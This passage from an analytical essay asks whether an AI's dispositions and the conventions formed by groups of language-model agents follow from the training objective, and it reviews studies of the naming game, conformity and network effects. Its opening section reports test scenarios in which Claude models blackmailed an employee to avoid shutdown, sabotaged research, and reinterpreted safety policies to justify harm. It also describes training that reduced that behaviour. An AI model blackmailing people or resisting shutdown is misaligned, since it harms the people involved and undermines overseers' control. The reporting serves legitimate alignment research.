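In one fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an employee named Kyle after reading in company emails that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether the training rewards had accidentally encouraged this or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in a very different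 situation, the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs in dramatic stories behave.

That fits the second formula, in which the earlier model's habits persist wherever changing them would not increase the reward. Some direct evidence also comes from a related test about sabotaging research, in which the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

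The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies that avoided those means. They compared this training data with other material by measuring how often the model misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

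| Training material | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with replies that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of those reasoned replies | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is surprising because training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the tests the model has to act. The result depended on Claude rewriting each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

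The two approaches also differed on broader audits, which looked for misbehaviour in situations unlike the tests. Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best of those compared. So two models could both score about 1% on the same tests and still have different dispositions. The problem of equal scores therefore also occurs in a commercial model.

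Training on documents also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a model that blackmails people in 19% of trials is still unsafe, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

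Li and colleagues also got large improvements by training models on documents about a spec before ordinary fine-tuning. In tests where an AI could do harm to avoid being replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in its Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning without the documents did about as well when there were enough demonstrations that included written reasoning.

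People worked hard to find these successes, which may not be typical. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, and one reason he gives for its new priorities is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. If developers could work that out from the objective, they wouldn't need to look inside the model.

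### Would a better objective close the gap?

A reductionist could reply that all these cases involve careless training. If developers completely specified what they wanted, the right disposition would follow, and we could deduce it from the specification.

Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that added detailed subrules and one that explained the reasons for each rule. Both additions improved behaviour, but explaining the rules helped more than adding subrules. In 20% of cases with the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm. Subrules reduced this to 12%, and reasons reduced it to 2%.

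*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers stronger support. In this study, AI agents invented training methods to fix ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, using public benchmarks to measure success. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in long test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So training against a measured failure can produce a disposition that carries over to new settings. But somebody had already noticed each of these failures and built a test for it, and there may be no benchmark for a habit that appears only after agents have interacted for weeks.

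CoinRun is a harder case for the reductionist because nothing was wrong with its reward. Langosco and colleagues left the reward unchanged and placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, which made the agent much better at going after the coin.

The reductionist can reply that the levels are part of the objective, since the formula averages over them. By the same reasoning, the training text is part of the prediction loss, so the two cheese models had different objectives. But the claim that dispositions reduce to the objective would then mean only that they depend on the objective together with everything the model read or played, which most people who deny the reduction would accept. The claim would also be much less useful, because nobody can look through trillions of tokens and see what a model will do when another agent jumps a queue.

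Even this larger objective covers only the contexts that occurred in training, and interaction quickly produces new ones. In the ten-letter game, two players' choices over five remembered rounds allow 100⁵, or ten billion, different histories, even though each agent has only one simple decision to make in each round. Training doesn't need to include them all, because models generalise, but the objective doesn't determine how they generalise. Training the agents together would add only the histories that arose during that training.

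Sometimes a complete specification doesn't determine which option agents will choose because it rewards several equally, as the payoffs in the letter game did. A developer who cared which letter the agents chose could reward only Q. If every group then chose Q, the reductionist would be right about that letter, but for the reductionist to be right in general, developers would have to do the same for every choice a group of agents might face.

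### From one model to a group

Suppose we made one population from copies of the affordable-cheese model and another from copies of the American-cheese model, and asked each to agree on what art to buy for a shared gallery. The first group might well settle on cheap prints and the second on American painters. Someone who knew only that the developers wanted models with certain tastes in cheese could not have predicted either rule. If we can't infer one agent's values from the intended objective, we also can't infer which norms a group of such agents will form, at least where the norms depend on those values.

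Some norms won't depend on the agents' values. Two populations with different values might both take turns speaking, for example, because any agents that want to reach a decision have a reason to. We could predict that norm without knowing much about the agents' values, but we would be predicting it from the situation they share, not from what their developers intended.

An experimenter can measure dispositions, however they arose, by testing one agent at a time, and a group's norms might follow from the results. This was roughly the case in the full-alphabet letter game, where anyone who had tested single agents could have predicted the letter "A", even though nobody could have found it in either formula.

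## How repeated pairwise play produces a shared convention

Testing single agents predicts which letter a group will settle on when the letter game uses the full alphabet, but not when it uses only two letters, Q and M. In the two-letter game, single agents open with each letter about half the time, yet for two of the four models in the experiment, all 40 groups settled on M. We have to follow the game move by move to see where that preference comes from.

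### One run of the game

The letter game is a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a group can come to share a word with nobody in charge. In the simplest mathematical version, each agent keeps a list of words. One agent says a word from its list to another. If the second agent also has that word, both delete all their other words. If it doesn't, it adds the word to its list. As pairs repeat this exchange, even agents this simple end up sharing one word.

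Ashery and colleagues replaced the lists with language models that have a memory of their last five rounds. In each round, their program reshuffles the ten letters for both agents, and each agent names one before seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

In the prompt, Ashery and colleagues describe a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and ask the agent which letter Player 1 should choose, but Player 2 is usually a different agent each time. If an agent meets one partner that plays M and then another that plays Q, its memory looks like a record of one partner who changed letters. The scoring rewards agreement only within a pair, not across the group.

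Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match about one time in ten, so most early rounds fail. In the two-letter game, where the choices are easier to track, an agent whose first round succeeded kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one whose first round failed switched 97.3% of the time. Keeping a letter after success and switching after failure can't produce agreement by itself, because when a Q player meets an M player, both switch and the number of Q players stays the same.

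Longer memories can break the deadlock. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash play a similar game and compared their choices with two simple rules. The better match was fictitious play, in which an agent expects its next partner to do what recent partners did. If a fraction b of the remembered partners chose a letter, choosing that letter is worth 100b − 50(1 − b) points on average. If three of the last five partners chose one letter and two chose another, the first is worth 40 points and the second is worth 10.

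Fictitious play increases the lead of whichever letter is ahead. Suppose 60% of moves in a two-letter game are Q, and every agent picks the letter it saw more often in its last five rounds. About 68% of agents will then pick Q. Each time the new moves fill everyone's memory, the share rises again, first to 81% and then to 95%. Real agents are less regular, but the groups in the ten-letter game followed a similar course. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Three of the four models had a shared letter by population round 15, where a population round is long enough for each agent to play once or twice on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

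Critics have called some of this trivial, since an agent that has just succeeded with a letter will obviously use it again. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the experimenters answer that this overlooks which letters win. The critics may be right about convergence, which much simpler agents also achieve, but fictitious play treats all letters alike and so can't explain why M beats Q.

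### A preference that appears only in play

Ashery and colleagues measured individual bias by asking agents with empty memories to choose their first letter, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. They then ran 40 groups per model.

| Model | Single agents that opened with M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
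| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Chance could easily explain how far each opening percentage is from 50%. The gap between the two columns reflects collective bias, the tendency of groups to settle on one option more often than they would from individual bias alone.

Llama 3 agents opened with M slightly less than half the time, but M still won every run. Magnifying their opening preference would have favoured Q. This is evidence against the explanation that single agents slightly preferred M, too weakly for the test to detect, and that the group magnified this preference. Such a preference could matter because even a small bias is enough to decide the winner in the simple mathematical version of the game.

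The evidence is weaker for Claude, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The size of the effect also depends on the letters. With Llama 3, X beat Y in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by listing what an agent does after each possible short history. The agent picks M 48.7% of the time on its second move, averaged over the four possible outcomes of the first round, and 56.3% of the time on its third, averaged over the eight most likely histories.

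Two of those histories show where the difference comes from. In one, the agent played M against Q and then Q against M. It has failed twice and seen each letter once from a partner, so it has little reason to prefer either, though it might copy the one it saw last. It picks M 85% of the time. In the other history, the letters are swapped. If the model treated the letters alike, it would pick Q 85% of the time, but it picks Q only 45% of the time. The agent therefore leans towards M after either history. This makes M a little more common, so agents succeed with M more often, and their successes make it more common still.

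I think these agents were never unbiased. They were neutral with an empty memory, which the experimenters happened to test first, but biased with certain other memories. Their collective bias is therefore no evidence of a preference that exists independently of the individual agents. But the biased memories arise only when agents play, and a little more testing of single agents wouldn't necessarily have helped predict the outcome. Llama 3.1 leans slightly towards Q on its second move, so someone who had tested single agents up to that point would have predicted the wrong winner.

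The reward score used in fine-tuning is probably not responsible either. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements with a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained. They used two meaningless strings, XtmT2C and hsa1P6, which the model was about equally likely to choose at first. By the second move it picked hsa1P6 63% of the time. They measured the model's choices without running a group, but a preference this strong could well decide a group's convention. Prediction loss seems unlikely to favour hsa1P6 as a move in a game, so the preference is more likely an accident of how the model generalises.

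### How many dissenters it takes

Once a group has settled on M, its agents might keep playing it because they have come to prefer it or because everyone else plays it. Ashery and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a committed minority, agents that always play the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that switched the whole group to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
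|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These figures come from ten runs per condition, except with Llama 3, which had three runs per condition and agents with a shorter memory of three rounds. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

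Agents that remembered only plays of M still stopped playing it when enough of the others played Q. So they conformed because of what others did, and the 50-point penalty for a mismatch acted as a mild sanction. This is the social maintenance the definition of a norm requires. When there were too few committed agents to reach the threshold, they kept playing their letter and most of the others kept playing theirs.

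The odd zero in the table comes from a Llama 3.1 group that Ashery and colleagues started with everyone playing Q. The group drifted to M without any committed agents. The payoffs allow either convention, but this model can sustain only M. M still counts as a convention in the sense used here, since Q would have earned just as many points. Even so, it begins to resemble a case where the group has only one workable option, because the model's dispositions keep it from staying at Q.

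### From 24 agents to thousands

Running a language model for every move is too expensive for very large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a cheaper way to play the two-word game. A remembered round has four possible forms, because each player chose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can therefore be in

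1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memory states. For each state, they gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its current state in this table and draws a word at random with the recorded probabilities.

The shortcut seems accurate. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Flint and colleagues compared 64 of the recorded probabilities with choices the model made when it wrote full answers. Four differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. Groups of live agents also picked winners at nearly the same rates as the simulated groups.

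Flint and colleagues did this for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. The prompt gives the words no context, so when a group agrees on "African" over "White", its agents are not expressing a view about people. Flint and colleagues say that by "collective misalignment" they mean a gap between single agents and groups, not a departure from human values.

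They found three kinds of gap, which Llama 3.1 groups of 24 illustrate well:

- With "American" and "Mexican", single agents lean towards "Mexican", and groups choose it more reliably than single agents do. Interaction amplifies the bias.
- With "White" and "African", single agents are neutral and groups favour "African". Interaction creates the bias.
- With "straight" and "gay", single agents prefer "straight" and groups favour "gay". Interaction reverses the bias.

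The simple mathematical naming game produces only the first. Its agents have a fixed preference between the two words, but a language model's preference changes with what is in its memory.

### The equation for a very large group

To find out what happens in an extremely large group, Flint and colleagues derived what physicists call a mean-field equation. It keeps track of the share of agents in each memory state and ignores which individual is where:

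dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents in memory state k, and dxₖ/dt is how fast that fraction is changing. The term −xₖ represents agents leaving state k, since every agent that plays gets a new entry in its memory and so leaves its old state. The double sum, which runs over all 1,365 states for each player, counts the agents that arrive in state k. When two agents meet at random, the first is in state i and the second in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent is in state k afterward.

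The recorded choices enter through Pₖ(i, j). Let q(i) be the probability that an agent in state i picks the first word. When the first player is in state i and the second is in state j, both pick that word with probability q(i)q(j), only the first player does with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), only the second does with probability (1 − q(i))q(j), and neither does with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). Each outcome puts the first player into one new state, so Pₖ(i, j) is the probability of the outcome that leads to k, or zero if none does.

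Suppose every agent remembers five successful rounds with the first word and is certain to choose it again. All the agents are in one state, so xₖ = 1 for that state. They all leave it when they play, which contributes −1, and they all return to it, which contributes +1. The total is zero, so the group keeps using the first word. Agreement on the second word works the same way.

Flint and colleagues used a standard calculation to test whether each consensus survives a small disturbance. Small departures from the consensus die out if the resulting number is negative and grow if it is positive. According to the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o gets −0.62 for agreement on "White" and −0.92 for agreement on "African", so a large group could sustain either. Where it ends up then depends on where it starts, and these groups start with empty memories. Llama 3.1 gets +0.43 for "White" and −0.45 for "African",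 so its agreement on "White" can't last. With "less" and "more", both of Llama's numbers are positive, and its large groups never agree.

The equation has no term for chance because coincidences average out in a very large group, although a few early ones can decide which convention a small group adopts. It also has no term for a loss or a reward, so training affects the outcome only through the probabilities q. The rest of the equation describes how agents meet and what they remember.

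### How much is left to chance

As groups grow, they settle on the same word in more of the runs, until they do so in every run. This takes only two agents when Llama groups choose between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 when QwQ groups choose between "Black" and "White".

Flint and colleagues report how often "African", the stronger word, won against "White" among GPT-4o agents at four group sizes. The entropy formula used for the two queueing rules gives the uncertainty about the winner, which for ten agents is −(0.720 log₂ 0.720 + 0.280 log₂ 0.280) = 0.341 + 0.514, or about 0.86 bits.

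| Agents | Runs won by "African" | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.86 bits |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

The preprint gave 0.626 for three agents, which is 0.95 bits. These bits measure how much of the outcome depends on chance events during the run, such as which agents meet and which word each one draws.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement among language models reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or random sampling. In this game, the answer seems to depend on group size. The outcome is close to a coin toss with three GPT-4o agents, but chance has little effect with a thousand.

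This helps the reductionist, because the case against reduction relied on pairs of runs with the same objective and different norms, and no such pair turned up among the groups of 1,000. It also counts against the hope that history would always keep norms independent of training, since companies may well run agents in the thousands.

### Why certainty isn't reduction

Even when an outcome is certain, it can't be attributed specifically to the training objective, because the runs also shared other conditions, such as group size. Llama's preference for "straight" gives way to "gay" only in groups of six or more. Someone who knew the objective and which word single agents favoured would still predict the wrong winner in those larger groups.

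Agents with similar opening preferences can also form groups that reach different conventions. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models have almost the same opening preference. Yet QwQ groups and Phi-4 groups converge on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups converge on "his". The models differ in how they respond to the histories that build up during play, which their opening preferences don't reveal.

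An even better case changes which agents can meet without changing the agents themselves. In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same recorded probabilities but placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks, where each agent meets only its neighbours. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two were GPT-4o pairs.

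One of these was "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger groups. When each agent had just four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. At the largest size, then, the arrangement alone determined the winner in these runs. Someone who knew all 1,365 probabilities but thought the two arrangements equally likely would still have one full bit of uncertainty about the winner.

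These agents had the same weights and therefore the same training, yet changing only the network reversed their convention. So GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" doesn't reduce to the training objective. In the 40 stable combinations, the convention that usually won was the same across networks but often differed between models.

### Networks and memory

Networks also affect whether a group agrees at all. Large Llama groups never settle on either "young" or "old" when any agent can meet any other, but they always do when each agent has four fixed partners. To test whether the small number of partners alone explained this, Passaro and colleagues kept that number the same but reshuffled the partners before every interaction, and agreement disappeared. Agreement seems to depend on the same neighbours meeting repeatedly, so that their memories come to resemble one another.

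The number of dissenters needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. Passaro and colleagues placed committed minorities on a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many more connections than the rest. The median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. A convention's strength therefore depends partly on the network, so testing the model alone would not measure it.

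Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied both memory length and network structure. They ran 432 games with ten letters on eight networks of 16 agents. Each agent had three partners and remembered its last two, five or ten rounds. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, connect any two agents in a few steps. The other four, which they call centralised, contain clusters of agents connected mostly to one another.

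Longer memories left more letters in use at the end on both kinds of network. An agent that remembers ten rounds keeps responding to moves that its neighbours have since abandoned. In the decentralised networks, 99.6% of rounds near the end were successful when agents remembered two rounds, compared with 85.2% when they remembered ten.

Increasing memory from two rounds to ten made decentralised networks settle more slowly (in 615 interactions, up from 419) and centralised ones much faster (in 190, down from 926). But "settling" here means only that the number of letters in use stopped changing much. The centralised groups had mostly split into clusters with their own letters. Agents inside a cluster succeed in nearly every round, so they have no reason to switch, while agents on the borders fail more often.

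Some of these splits might have disappeared if the games had run longer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped each game after 1,600 interactions, or 100 for every agent in the group. Passaro and colleagues, who used only two words, ran games up to a thousand times as long relative to group size, and found that sparse networks could take twelve times as long to agree. Still, a developer who changes an agent's memory from two rounds to ten may turn one shared convention into several local ones without any retraining.

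### What tests of single agents can predict

Reductionists have a good reply to this. Flint and colleagues predicted what groups would do by questioning single agents. They recorded 1,365 probabilities, added a rule for who meets whom, and ran a simulation. The simulation includes nothing about the group beyond its members and their meetings. Even the reversals follow from how individual agents respond to what they remember.

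*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) provides the best support for this reply and shows what the reply requires. The paper studies how a political post spreads through a network of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent is told how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post, then decides whether to share it. This isn't a convention, since agents earn nothing by matching each other, but it involves the same problem of getting from individual choices to a collective outcome.

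The researchers first questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed, and number of those accounts that had shared it. They then used the answers to predict how posts would spread through the whole network. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including the number of initial sharers a post needs to reach most of the network.

A simpler version of the test, which used only the proportion of an agent's contacts that shared a post, failed because the number of contacts also mattered. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The simpler test's predictions were worse on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others, and whether they were too high or too low depended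 on the post. To predict the group's behavior, Baumann and Starnini had to question agents in the situations they would meet in the network, so they first needed to know something about the network.

Their success also depended on a simple set-up. The agents had no memory, and the prompt contained everything that could affect their decision. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that good predictions are to be expected in that case. Flint and colleagues' agents do have memories, but with two words and five rounds, the possible memories are few enough to list. With ten letters there are more than ten billion, and the possible memories of agents that write to one another in ordinary language can't be listed at all. In those cases, an experimenter could test only a sample of situations and would probably have to run the group to find out which ones come up.

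So the reductionist is right that these conventions follow from individual dispositions, together with the interaction structure and, in small groups, luck. If calculation shows that a model can sustain agreement on only one of two words, we can rule out the other for any very large group without simulating it, so on Bedau's definition the convention isn't even weakly emergent. Where both words are stable, as with GPT-4o's "White" and "African", we have to work through the equation step by step from the empty memories to see which one the group adopts.

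But all of these predictions start from measured dispositions, which nobody has derived from a training objective. For example, researchers found Llama 3.1's tendency to choose M after two failed rounds only by asking the model for its next letter.

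## How following the majority holds a group away from its members' preferences

The agents in the letter game earned points for matching their partners. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave agents no reward for agreeing. They showed each agent which opinion every other agent supported and asked which one it wanted to support. Some groups kept supporting an opinion that most of their members would have rejected if the others had been evenly split.

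### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". A population was usually 50 copies of one model choosing between two opinions. At each step, a program picked one agent at random and gave it a shuffled list of the other agents' current opinions. The agent's answer then replaced its previous opinion. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt didn't include the opinion they had last given.

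One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B started out evenly divided, they consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started with biological sex, some runs ended on each position, and when 45 did, virtually every run stayed with biological sex. But Gemma groups always settled on renewable energy, however few agents started with it, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B always settled on self-identification. Whether a starting majority can keep a group from the position it would otherwise choose depends on the model and the topic.

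De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "collective misalignment", meaning that the group has departed from the choice it makes when it starts evenly split. That choice may have nothing to do with what the group's developers intended, since they presumably didn't intend any preference between, for example, cats and dogs.

### Two numbers for each model and topic

Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. Then m is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues found that for almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent picks A closely follows

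P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. A larger β makes agents follow the majority more closely, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The agent's bias, h, is in the same units as m, so an agent with h = 0.2 responds to an evenly split group as an unbiased agent would to a 60 to 40 split in favour of A.

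De Marzo and colleagues estimated h from answers that agents gave while they could see the list, so an agent's "preference" here means the way it leans when the others are evenly split. They describe the agents as individually aligned, but h doesn't measure what an agent would say if nobody else were mentioned. The two may differ, because the letter game showed that agents can lean one way with an empty memory and another way during play.

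### The point at which a group gets stuck

To find where a group will settle, we can work out the effect of the next answer. Count an answer as 1 if it supports A and −1 if it supports B. Its average is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(β(m + h)). The group is at rest when this average matches its current balance:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose the agents lean towards A, so h is positive. Plotting the right-hand side against m gives an S-shaped curve, and the group is at rest where this curve crosses the diagonal, the line on which both sides are equal. Support for A grows where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrinks where it lies below. If β is 1 or less, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, on A's side. If β is greater than 1 and h is small, it crosses three times. A group at either outer crossing returns to it after a small disturbance, but a group at the middle crossing keeps moving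 in the direction it was pushed.

A larger h slides the curve to the left, which brings the middle crossing closer to the one on B's side. At a critical value of h the two merge, and the curve only touches the diagonal there. Its slope at that point must be 1, like the diagonal's. The slope is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), and the tanh term equals m because the group is at rest, so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

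Rearranging the rest condition gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting this value of m gives the critical bias:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

With a bias of 0.2, below the critical value, the crossings are at about −0.87, −0.43 and 0.98. If we ignore chance, a group in which more than about 72% of agents start with B settles with about 94% supporting B, and any other group settles with about 99% supporting A. With a bias of 0.3, only the crossing on A's side remains, and even a group that starts with everyone supporting B moves to A.

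The stuck agents can have a strong preference for A. At β = 2, an agent with a bias just under the critical value picks A 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. At β = 5, the critical bias is about 0.61, and an agent with a bias of 0.5 picks A 99% of the time in an even split. Yet a group of these agents will stay with B if 90% of them start with it. A developer who tested them only in balanced groups would see them pick A almost every time and have no sign that a group could stay with B.

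### How many topics are at risk

Gemma 3 27B can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for ChatGPT (in this study, GPT-5 mini set to minimal reasoning). Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to follow the majority less strongly and to have fewer such pairs.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the agents leaned against. The critical line correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the side they preferred. The S-shaped curve also held across five prompt wordings and three sampling temperatures. But changing the wording shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the line, so both values depend on the prompt as well as the model.

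Studies disagree about whether the majority's pull weakens in large groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reported that it weakens as groups grow, until they can no longer reach agreement. In the 2026 study, the pull stayed the same or rose slightly in groups of 20 to 500, at least for the three models tested. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that differences in how well models count likely explain the disagreement. The majority's pull on GPT-4o was about 7 but declined as the list of opinions got longer, and the decline disappeared when the prompt gave the totals. The newer reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly and showed no decline. With better models, larger groups may therefore be able to fall into this kind of trap.

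### A history that no member remembers

A group with two stable states can stay in the one it was pushed into after the push ends. Physicists call this hysteresis, and the standard example is a piece of iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

De Marzo and colleagues produced this effect by adding stubborn agents that never change their opinion. When they added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents, the 50 switched to that view and kept it after the 35 were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because that pair of opinions lies outside the region where groups get stuck. For some pairs well inside that region, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to cause a lasting switch.

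The same mathematics predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. They change the balance that the others see, and the group tips when its current resting point disappears. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, about 20 stubborn supporters of B would tip a group of 50 that had settled on A, but three stubborn supporters of A would bring it back. The unwanted state, B, is therefore much easier to leave than to enter, though it can last indefinitely if nobody disturbs it.

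De Marzo and colleagues also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in small steps. With the same number present, the group could be on either side, depending on whether that number had been rising or falling. No agent could have remembered the earlier steps, since each saw only the current list under newly made-up names, so the history was stored in the list. Resetting the list to an even split would have erased that history without changing anything inside the agents.

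Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect with claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They measured how likely an agent was to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorsed it, and how likely a believer was to keep it. In groups of 30, a claim took hold only when permanent believers made up a substantial share of the group. Once everyone believed it, they kept believing it even after the permanent believers were gone. The difference between the share of permanent believers needed to establish a claim and the share needed to sustain it was largest for implausible temperatures. Near the tipping point, some groups accepted a claim and others rejected it under identical conditions.

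However, Banerjee and Moghaddas used small models and a prompt that made agents responsive to their peers. When they gave agents a sceptical persona instead, no number of endorsements made them adopt the claim. An operator may be able to remove this kind of lock-in by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt.

A group can also get stuck on a wrong answer to a factual question. In the model of *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), agents adopt the answer that most of their peers give, weighted by confidence. The group ends up wrong if the share of agents that start out right is below μr/(1 + μr), where μ is the fraction of wrong agents that share one mistake and r is their confidence relative to the agents that are right. If everyone is equally confident and all the wrong agents make the same mistake, more than half the group must start out right. If only half of the wrong agents share a mistake, the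 share must be more than a third. Copies of one model might well make the same mistakes, which would move the required share closer to half.

### Whether the model's two numbers are enough

As in the letter game, a reductionist can point out that the predictions rest on tests of single agents, since both β and h come from the trained model and its prompt. Itkin goes further, replacing each language model with a few fitted numbers and simulating societies on a laptop. This works best when every agent reacts to the same information about the whole group, as De Marzo's agents did. When agents see only their neighbours or their own community, treating them as one average agent leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the group grows.

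Training can also move the point on which agents agree. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents argue about twelve topics for five rounds, starting from assigned opinions. In most of the six models, the model's own view of the topic influenced agents more than the other agent did. They then fine-tuned one model on Telegram messages about climate change, with a separate version for each level of agreement, and the point of convergence moved accordingly. This outcome does seem to reflect training. But a pair of agents has no majority to follow, so these dialogues lacked the main force that held De Marzo's groups in place.

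When a group has two resting points, β and h don't determine which one it will be at. The Gemma agents that supported self-identification and those that supported biological sex had the same weights, prompt, β and h. They differed only in where their groups had started or what had happened to them. As in Flint and colleagues' GPT-4o groups, which could sustain either of two words, the agents' individual dispositions determined only which outcomes were possible.

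A better reply for the reductionist is that the experimenters started those groups with a majority against the agents' bias. When Gemma agents started from an even split, they reliably settled on the option they were biased toward. If most real populations start that way, hysteresis will seldom matter, and someone who knows the bias will usually predict the outcome.

That seems right for a new population with a clear bias and no outside interference. But a real population might start with an old prompt that favours one side, or meet a few agents instructed never to give way. De Marzo and colleagues also point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts far more than others can look like a majority. And where the bias is close to zero, a few chance answers at the start could decide the outcome. Whether history matters therefore depends partly on how people run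 the agents, which can't be inferred from the training objective.

### How values spread and drift

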